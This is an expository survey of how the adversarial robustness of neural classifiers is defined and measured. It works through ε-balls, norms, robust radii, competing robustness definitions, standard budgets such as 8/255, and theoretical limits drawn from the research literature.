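# Measuring the adversarial robustness of neural classifiers: constant predictions within an ε-ball, and the share of inputs that have them

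## Classifiers, small perturbations and the loss

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it lies close to one the classifier gets right. Researchers have found such inputs for almost every kind of neural network they have tried. They usually report a network's robustness as the percentage of test inputs at which no change up to a stated size causes an error. That percentage depends on which changes they count as small, how thoroughly they search for changes that cause errors, and what they include in the count.

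### From an input to a prediction

A neural classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, written x, as input. For an image, these numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has three colour values for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The network passes x through a series of layers, most of which apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, written θ, which are the numbers inside those linear maps.

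What comes out is one score per class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for K classes, are the logits. They can be any real numbers, so a final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

People read $p_k$ as the probability that the network assigns to class k. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit because the exponential preserves order. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts class 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the top score.

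The margin records how far a prediction is from flipping. For an input whose true class is y, it is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. In the example, the margin is 2 if the true class is class 1 and −2 if it is class 2. Sign conventions vary. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) subtract in the opposite order, so their attacker tries to make the quantity large.

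### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a single number for how badly the network did on one example. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

With the logits above, the loss is 0.17 if class 1 is true and 2.17 if class 2 is. Loss tends to fall as the margin rises. With two classes, the margin determines the loss exactly, $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, but with more classes it does not. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means the prediction is correct, because the true class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log K (about 2.30 for ten classes) means the prediction is wrong. Between these values the prediction may be right or wrong, so a perturbation can raise the loss a lot without changing the predicted class.

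Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes, and takes a small step the other way. An attack swaps the roles. It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, with one entry per pixel value. The same procedure, backpropagation (the chain rule applied layer by layer), delivers both. For the cross-entropy loss the chain rule gives

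$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The first coefficient is negative and the others are positive. A small step along this gradient therefore tends to lower the true class's logit and raise the logits of the other classes, with the most weight on those that already have the highest probability. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, all the coefficients are close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, which can stall a search.

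### A classifier to compute by hand

Two inputs and two classes are enough to see all of this in numbers. Take the linear classifier with score

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2$$

which predicts class +1 when z is positive and class −1 otherwise. Its decision boundary is the line $x_2 = 2x_1$. To fit it to the definitions above, let z be the logit of class +1 and give class −1 a constant logit of 0. The margin is then z for an input whose true class is +1, and −z for one whose true class is −1.

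At the point (1, 1), with true class +1, the score and the margin are both 1. The softmax gives class +1 a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the score is (2, −1) at every point because the classifier is linear. The gradient of the loss at this point is about (−0.54, 0.27), so lowering $x_1$ or raising $x_2$ raises the loss, and the loss is twice as sensitive to $x_1$. Moving to (0.9, 1.1) lowers the score to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.40, but the prediction is still +1.

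### How adversarial examples came to light

Attacks of this kind predate their name. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when researchers studying spam filters showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). The detectors used counts of keywords in a file's structure. Removing keywords tends to break a file, so the attack only added them, choosing each by the gradient of the detector's score. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector.

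Neural networks appeared much more robust in the same experiment. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops before making progress, rather than to real resistance. A modified search that also pulled files towards typical harmless ones worked better.

To find out what image networks had learned, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's classification. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see a different background or a reshaped object. The changes they found were almost invisible, and they coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

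Two small networks misclassified only about 1.6% of MNIST's test digits and none of the training digits. Changes chosen to cause errors, averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1), reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in either network.

High test accuracy does not rule out misclassified inputs very close to correctly classified ones. A test set estimates the error rate on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, but it consists of isolated points and does not measure accuracy in their neighbourhoods. Adding random noise to those points rarely reveals the problem, because the noise hardly ever points in a harmful direction. Most people had assumed that a network accurate on test inputs would also be accurate right beside them, since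 an imperceptible change to a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of a truck. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that the misclassified inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie near virtually every test case, much as there is a rational number near every real number.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation. If a linear score has n inputs whose weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in whichever direction makes the score worse, the score shifts by εmn. With thousands of pixels, these tiny moves add up to a large shift, whereas random moves mostly cancel. The paper's simplest example is a linear classifier of the same form as the one above, with 784 inputs, that tells 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could move by 0.25. That is a large change,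 although people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to either ink or blank. Applying the argument to deep networks depends on the further claim that they, too, behave almost linearly over short distances.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes added to x. "Small" then needs a measure of the size of δ, and four are in common use:

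- The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that change at all: $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of i with $\delta_i \neq 0$. (Strictly it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count as it was.)
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: $\|\delta\|_1 = |\delta_1| + \dots + |\delta_n|$.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

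The perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0) has size 2 under ℓ0, 7 under ℓ1, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as one change under ℓ0 however many of its three colour values differ. They also acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

The norm determines which perturbations an attacker may use. With an ℓ1 budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change four colour values across their whole range, or all 3,072 by about 0.0013 each. Attacks under ℓ1 tend to concentrate their changes on a few values. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) examined whether this is necessary by keeping the total budget and also limiting the change to each value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily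 trained network, attacks with limits of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success.

An ℓ∞ budget instead limits the change to each value separately and puts no further limit on the total, so every pixel may change at once. The most common setting is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. An 8-bit pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. One storage step is therefore 1/255, and this budget lets each colour value of each pixel rise or fall by at most eight steps. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0, since the result must still be a valid image.

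*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, limits ℓ∞ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These limits come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still treat 8/255 as the standard limit for CIFAR-10. Limits in different norms can't be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on its ℓ2 leaderboard.

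### What the attacker knows, and training against attacks

Computing an input gradient requires the network. White-box access means that the attacker has it, and Jung and Szyller list the architecture, weights, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients as part of this access. Real attackers often have less, but evaluators assume white-box access partly because they want to measure the worst case and partly because secrecy protects less than it seems to. An attacker who can collect similar data can train a substitute network, craft adversarial inputs against it, and use them on the original network. In the PDF experiments, attacks using substitutes trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge.

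The main defence is adversarial training, which replaces training inputs with perturbed versions that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated this as minimising, over the weights, the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls adversarial training the most widely studied family of defences. He compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found that they were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images, depending on the benchmark.

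### The order of work

The evaluator first specifies the norm, ε, and what has to stay the same within that distance of an input. The evaluator then searches around each test input for a violation, normally by following the input gradient uphill. If the search finds nothing, it may have failed, as it did in the PDF experiment because of flat regions, so the evaluator next checks the search itself.

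If the network and available computing resources allow it, the evaluator can also prove that an input has no violation. Getting an exact answer for every input is usually impractical because the problem is NP-hard even for very small networks, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. According to Croce and colleagues, attacks give an upper bound on the true rate and proofs give a lower bound. The evaluator then calculates the rate, which depends on the choice of denominator, and interprets it together with the norm, the ε and the attack that produced it.

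## Stating the condition: the same prediction throughout a ball

To say what has to stay the same near an input, an evaluator needs a classifier f, an input x, a norm and a size ε. The classifier is robust at x if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here f(x) is the predicted class, so the scores behind it may change by any amount as long as the same class scores highest. The inputs x' that satisfy the inequality form the ε-ball around x. For two-dimensional inputs, the ball is a disc under the ℓ2 norm and a square under the ℓ∞ norm. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) states the condition in almost exactly this form for ℓ∞.

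The condition must hold for all x' in the ball, so a single x' with a different prediction refutes it, but establishing it requires ruling out such an x' anywhere in the ball. A CIFAR-10 picture stored in 8-bit values has up to 17 possible values per entry within 8/255, and so up to 17^3,072 neighbours, a number with 3,780 digits, which is too many to check one by one. Replacing "for all" with "for most" gives a much weaker condition. The experiments with random noise showed that networks can meet it while having adversarial examples at nearly every input.

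The condition applies to a single input x, so a classifier can satisfy it for one picture and not for another. Adding "for all x" would turn it into global robustness, which no useful classifier satisfies.

### The robust radius

A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same input, so a classifier that is robust at x for one ε is also robust there for every smaller ε. Each input therefore has a threshold, the robust radius, which is the distance to the nearest input that receives a different prediction. Bastani and colleagues define it as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the sizes at which the condition fails:

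$$\rho(f, x) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : f \text{ is not robust at } x \text{ for size } \varepsilon\}$$

Take the classifier with score $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the point (0.6, 0.5). The score is 0.7, so the prediction is +1, and it changes once the score falls to 0. Under ℓ∞, both inputs can move by ε. The most damaging move lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which takes 2ε + ε = 3ε off the score. Under ℓ2, the most damaging move goes straight against the gradient (2, −1), which has length √5, and a step of length ε takes √5·ε off the score. Hence

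$$\rho_\infty = \frac{0.7}{3} \approx 0.233, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.313$$

The nearest inputs with a different prediction are about (0.367, 0.733) under ℓ∞ and (0.32, 0.64) under ℓ2. Under ℓ1, the smallest change that reaches a different prediction alters only $x_1$, which has the larger weight, so the radius is 0.7/2 = 0.35. A radius therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used.

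This classifier predicts −1 when the score is exactly 0, so under ℓ∞ the condition holds for every ε below 0.7/3 and fails at 0.7/3. If ties went to +1, it would also hold at 0.7/3. In both cases, the infimum of the ε values at which it fails is 0.7/3. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call this distance the maximal safe radius in *When to Trust AI*.

Deep networks have no such formula, but an upper bound on the robust radius is easy to get. If an input at distance d from x has a different prediction, the radius is at most d.

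### Constant, correct, or right about every input

Researchers use "robust" for at least three different conditions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare with f(x'), the prediction for the perturbed input x'. They call a violation "prediction change" when f(x') differs from the original prediction f(x), "corrupted instance" when it differs from the original input's true class c(x), and "error region" when it differs from the perturbed input's true class c(x'). Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two of the three under other names.

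| Condition, for every x' in the ball | In symbols | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is constant | f(x') = f(x) | prediction change |
| The prediction is constant and correct | f(x') = c(x) | corrupted instance; constant in the ball |
| The prediction is right about each perturbed input | f(x') = c(x') | error region; exact in the ball |

The names are misleading. "Constant in the ball" sounds like the condition in the top row, but it also requires the correct label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness with the true label and, a few lines later, the maximal safe radius with the predicted one, so anyone comparing two papers has to read the formulas.

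A classifier that labels every input "cat" has a constant prediction in every ball, whatever its size or norm, so its robust radius is infinite everywhere. Its prediction is correct at the center of a ball only if the center is a picture of a cat, and it is correct throughout the ball only if every input in the ball is a picture of a cat.

Two assumptions make all three conditions equivalent at an input x. If the classifier is right about x, then f(x) = c(x), and "constant" is equivalent to "constant and correct". If no perturbation in the ball changes the true class, then c(x') = c(x), and "constant and correct" is equivalent to "right about each perturbed input". Diochnos and colleagues call this second assumption truth proximity. It is reasonable for photographs when human judgement defines the true class and the perturbed pictures look alike to people.

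Without truth proximity, the conditions can conflict, and even a perfect classifier can fail. Suppose the true class in the two-input example is +1 exactly when $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive, so the classifier is never wrong. At (0.6, 0.5), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its prediction changes within the ball because the true class does. A constant prediction throughout that ball would be wrong for some of the inputs in it.

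Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether a chosen few of them add up to an odd number, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. At every input, a classifier that computes the function perfectly fails to be both constant and correct throughout the ball, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. Gourdeau (2023) points out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that a classifier which always gives the same answer fails at only half of the inputs when all strings are equally likely. Choosing between the two by this condition alone would therefore favor the useless constant classifier.

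The error can also go in the other direction and make a poor classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits and the learned rule lists 20. In a random string, about 10 of the 20 bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of those to change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes". To cause a mistake, the attacker can set the 2 bits on the true list to 1, which makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule usually still answers "no". By their formulas, the average number of flips is about 10 for a change of prediction and at most 3 for an error.

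Both groups prefer the condition that compares f(x') with c(x'). That seems right for theory, since it is the only condition that a perfect classifier always meets. But it is hard to use in practice because it requires the true class of every perturbed input, and a test set gives the true class only of the originals. Evaluators of image classifiers therefore check whether the prediction is constant and correct throughout the ball, and choose ε small enough that they can assume truth proximity.

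### Which norm, and which inputs count

Meeting the condition in one norm guarantees little in another. The standard limits for CIFAR-10 are an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside this ℓ∞ ball has radius 8/255, about 0.031, and the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside this ℓ2 ball has radius 0.5/√3,072, about 2.3/255. Robustness at an image in one setting therefore guarantees robustness in the other only up to a small fraction of the standard radius. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice and left more comprehensive notions to later work.

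An evaluator also has to decide whether x' must be a valid input. For images, this usually means that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The restriction removes part of the ball, so it can only make the condition easier to meet. In the two-input example, the point (0.9, 0.95) has score 0.85 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.85/3 ≈ 0.283. The nearest input with a different prediction has $x_2$ ≈ 1.23. If $x_2$ cannot exceed 1, the attacker must lower $x_1$ to 0.5, and the radius rises to 0.4. The restriction removes the most from the balls around dark and bright images, which have many values close to 0 or 1.

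Rounding also matters if the attacker must submit an ordinary 8-bit file. Many papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is slightly too small (8/255 is about 0.03137). With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can move each pixel value by at most seven steps on the 8-bit grid instead of eight.

Other kinds of data need other restrictions. The attack on PDF detectors could add keywords but not remove them, so the attacker could not have produced most of the points in an ordinary norm ball around a file.

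### When the ball is too large

If ε is large enough, the ball around an input contains inputs that belong to another class, and a classifier can meet the condition only by misclassifying them. Suppose two labelled examples have different classes. If they lie within 2ε of each other, their balls overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. If they lie within ε of each other, each is in the other's ball, so a classifier that is constant and correct at one must misclassify the other, even when it is unperturbed.

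Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, illustrate this with a few points in the plane. One at (1, 1) belongs to class A and one at (2, 1) to class B. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the unmodified class B point counts as an adversarial example for the class A point. A budget of 0.5 avoids this problem. But a single ε for the whole dataset has to be small enough for the places where the classes are closest, even though a larger budget would be harmless around points with no neighbours of the other class nearby, such as one at (−2, 1).

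Their remedy is to trim each data point's ε-ball to the point's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other data point. The adversary may move an input anywhere within its trimmed ball. Cells never overlap, so a classifier can make the same correct prediction throughout each trimmed ball, however large ε becomes. When ε is below half the smallest distance between any two data points, the trimming does not change the measured accuracy.

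This solves the problem of contradictory requirements, but as ε grows without limit, the measure comes to reward agreement with nearest-neighbour matching. Kim and colleagues prove that the classifier that scores best on the data is then the one that gives each input the label of its nearest data point, and that it is unique except on the borders between cells. Nearest-neighbour matching is a good standard only if the chosen distance tracks the true classes, and raw pixel distance tracks them badly for photographs. The cells also depend on the dataset, since adding pictures shrinks them even when the new pictures belong to the same class.

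### How far apart the classes are

One can measure whether the usual budgets are small enough to avoid such conflicts. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used an exact search to compute the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class in four datasets. The datasets include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

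| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance, test image to training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Balls around images of different classes cannot overlap if ε is less than half the distance between the images. All four datasets meet this condition. SVHN has the lowest limit on ε, at 0.047, or about 12/255. CIFAR-10's limit is about 27/255.

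These figures leave out a few images. In SVHN, one training picture appears twice with different labels and another is clearly mislabelled, so Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images before taking the minimum. Restricted ImageNet has three pictures that each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy examples. No classifier can match both labels of a duplicated picture, at any ε.

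Yang and colleagues also proved that separation is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of size less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays correct. To check that ordinary networks can represent something similar, they trained networks with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, such a network classified every test image correctly, and attacks at 0.031 made it misclassify only 0.01% of them. Training on the test set is cheating, and they present the result only as evidence that such networks exist. It doesn't show how to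 find one without the test images.

Separation varies with the data and the norm. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports measurements on thirteen datasets, counting a dataset as separated even if its separation radius was only 0.00001. Eight met this low threshold without changes, but two would have needed 21% and 32% of their points removed. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are typically well apart in the feature spaces of three trained networks, under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

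Whether MNIST's classes are well separated can depend on the norm, which may explain why the sources seem to disagree. Gourdeau uses the digits as an example of classes that are not well separated, because a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. Yang and colleagues find MNIST's classes the furthest apart of the four datasets. The extra strokes cover few pixels, so the change is small under ℓ0, but each of those pixels has to go from blank to ink, so the change is close to the largest possible under ℓ∞.

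### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

The standard budgets are conventions, and early papers used other values. Bastani and colleagues, for example, set ε to 20 on the 0–255 scale for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, two and a half times today's CIFAR-10 limit. Yang and colleagues took their 0.031 for CIFAR-10 from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues took the 8/255 and 4/255 limits on their leaderboard from earlier work, assuming that no allowed change alters the true label.

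*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test of whether people can see perturbations of these sizes. In it, 26 volunteers saw an original face photograph beside a perturbed copy and said which one had been altered, or that the two were the same. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. At 8/255 they were right 61% of the time, so a perturbation of that size is not reliably invisible, at least on high-resolution faces viewed side by side. Visibility alone doesn't undermine the condition, which requires only that the image's class stay the same, and faint noise on a picture of a face doesn't change its class.

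The more serious test is whether people still see the original class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the perturbed versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, so the attack had in effect changed the class of the image.

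The three raters all belonged to the research team. Some CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to recognise even before an attack, but this cannot explain the whole effect, because the raters were about 25% less accurate on the perturbed images than on their originals. If their labels are right, truth proximity fails at 8/255 for roughly 7% of the test set. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases from CIFAR-100 within the same limit, including a house that people overwhelmingly took for a road and a sea that they took for a mountain.

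This is compatible with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, because they compared photographs with other photographs in the same dataset. The ball around a photograph contains a vast number of images that nobody took, and some of those can look like another class even if the nearest real example of that class is far away. The gaps show that the condition does not contradict the labels in the dataset, but not that the label is right for every image in the ball.

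### What a norm ball leaves out

A ball also excludes many images that look the same to a person. Raising every pixel value by 20/255 makes a photograph slightly brighter and puts it far outside the standard ball. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost the full range, which is close to the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. Croce and colleagues list alternatives that researchers have tried in order to match human perception more closely, including spatial changes, colour changes, and small changes to a network's internal representation instead of the pixels. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient". The invalid CIFAR-10 images cast some doubt even on "necessary" at 8/255, because a good classifier should change its answer for those images.

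Distance can also be a misleading measure when changes are large. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack. His method starts from a correctly classified picture and keeps the loss low while forcing the perturbation to be at least a given size, so the network's prediction stays the same as the picture turns into coloured noise. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 distance of 16 (32 times the standard ℓ2 limit), the network still gave the original label every time, with confidence close to 1. A second network, used as a stand-in for an independent observer, recognised 48.5% of the pictures. When Borji instead added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to each picture, the second network recognised only about 15%. Perturbations of equal size can therefore differ greatly in how recognisable they leave a picture. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the attacked network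 on the attacked images, though the pilot was too small to compare the two kinds of noise. When a picture no longer shows anything, a constant prediction is a fault.

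## Why the condition cannot hold at every input

People who call complete robustness unattainable can mean three things. One is the theorem that no classifier that predicts at least two classes has a constant prediction in every ball. Another is the claim that the classes in some problems lie too close together or overlap too much for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. The third is the observation that existing networks have adversarial examples near many ordinary test inputs. The theorem needs almost no assumptions, but it has little bearing on how robust a classifier is in practice. The claims about data and existing networks matter more and are harder to establish.

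### A chain of small steps

Suppose a classifier gives input a one class and input b another, and every point on the straight line between them is a valid input. Choose any ε, however small, and cut the line into N equal steps that are each shorter than ε:

$$x_i = a + \frac{i}{N}(b - a), \quad i = 0, 1, \dots, N, \qquad \frac{\|b-a\|}{N} < \varepsilon$$

The predictions at $x_0 = a$ and $x_N = b$ differ, so the prediction must change between some pair of neighbours $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. Each of the two is in the other's ball, so the classifier is robust at neither. The argument works for any classifier, however accurate, and for any norm. (Under ℓ0, where a smaller step still counts as a full change, one can change the entries one at a time, and the argument holds for every ε of at least 1.)

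If a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat and one of a truck, some images between them must fail the standard condition. The two photographs differ by at most 1 in any pixel value, so each step of a cross-fade in 32 equal steps changes every value by less than 8/255. The prediction is cat for the first of the 33 images and truck for the last, so two consecutive images must receive different predictions, and the classifier fails the condition at both.

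Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove a slightly stronger version. They pick a point where the prediction switches, so every ball around it contains both predictions. The robust radius there is 0, so this one input is a counterexample to global robustness for every ε. Their example has one feature and five training points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. Standard software fits a rule that predicts class 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 is at least 0. The rule classifies all five points correctly and switches at about 0.6946.

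In the version they published in 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva also looked for such failures in image networks. They gave a verifier two copies of the same network and had it search for two inputs within ε of each other that the network classifies differently. For three small networks, it found a pair in under a minute at every ε they tried, down to 0.001. For two convolutional networks, it reached the one-hour time limit, although the theorem guarantees that pairs exist there too.

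The proof needs a chain of valid inputs from one class to another, with each step no longer than ε. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and ε is smaller than 1/255, each ball contains only its own centre and every classifier is trivially robust. Most images in the cross-fade are mixtures that no camera would produce. If only real photographs counted as valid inputs, and photographs of different classes were always more than ε apart, no such chain would exist and the proof would fail.

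### What a failure at the boundary implies elsewhere

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from the theorem: "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". Evaluators usually test robustness at inputs from a dataset, as in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that prove properties of neural networks. The 2025 version of their paper softens some of the wording, calling these experiments "inconclusive" instead of "misguided", but keeps the claim.

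Robustness at a point is a property of a classifier and an input together, so the rule's failure at 0.6946 does not make it fail at other inputs. The training point 0.7 is about 0.0054 from the boundary, so the rule is robust there for every smaller ε. The other four training points have robust radii between 0.29 and 0.70. At ε = 0.1, the rule is therefore robust at four of the five points. A report of 80% would be correct for those five points, but not as a statement about every number on the line.

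Part of the disagreement comes from a definition that Izza and Marques-Silva quote from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). It calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily guarantee a constant prediction "within some set around x". Izza and Marques-Silva read this set as a ball of the same size at every input, which the theorem rules out. If the set may shrink as the input approaches the boundary, the example rule satisfies the definition everywhere except at the switching point.

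They anticipate the reply that evaluators care about inputs from some distribution, and their objections to it are better. They point out that evaluators infer the distribution from a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, and that an improbable input can still occur. They also argue that robustness on a fixed test set has little use, because nobody needs a classifier for inputs they already have. That argument would apply equally to accuracy on a test set. In both cases, the test inputs are a sample used to estimate the rate on new inputs from the same source.

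### Classes that overlap

Sometimes an input doesn't determine its class. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a picture that looks like a cat and could also be the back of a dog. If 70% of the inputs that look exactly like x are cats, even the best possible classifier is wrong about 30% of them. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

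$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right]$$

Requiring robustness can only raise the minimum error. If a classifier is constant and correct throughout an input's ε-ball, it is still correct when the input moves to a random point in that ball and keeps its label. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed its accuracy on moved inputs, which can't exceed one minus the Bayes error of the moved data. Moving the inputs mixes the classes together, and Zhang and Sun prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, moving inputs within ε = 0.15 under ℓ∞ raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%.

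Zhang and Sun also give a tighter formula, which puts the ceiling for the Moons dataset at 85.72%. A network they trained for provable robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the formula gives a ceiling of 67.49%. They note that the best certified accuracy there rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

The tighter formula does not always give a valid ceiling on robust accuracy. It moves each input within its ε-ball, then counts the moved input as a failure if a second ball of the same size, centred on the moved input, reaches a region that favours another class. It therefore counts conflicts up to 2ε from the original input, while the condition extends only to ε. Suppose every input of class A is at 0, every input of class B is at 1, and ε is 0.45. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 is constant and correct in both balls, so its robust accuracy is 100%, but the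 formula gives a ceiling of about 61%.

Attack results also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 figure. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues classified 7,371 of 10,000 test images correctly after AutoAttack at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of that radius, must be at least as high. An attack can overestimate robust accuracy, but AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for more than 600 images for the true rate to be below 67.49%. The figure also depends on an estimate of how densely each class fills a space of 3,072 dimensions, which can only be rough when it is made from tens of thousands of images.

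The same paper derives other ceilings from a stricter condition, under which a classifier fails at any input whose label is at all uncertain. Even an input that is a cat 99% of the time counts as a complete failure. Zhang and Sun answer the objection that real classes are well separated by noting that human annotators disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10's images. Under the stricter condition, this disagreement alone would keep the ceiling below 67% even with no perturbation, yet ordinary networks match more than 95% of the test labels. The disagreement shows that some error is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the unavoidable error is close to a third.

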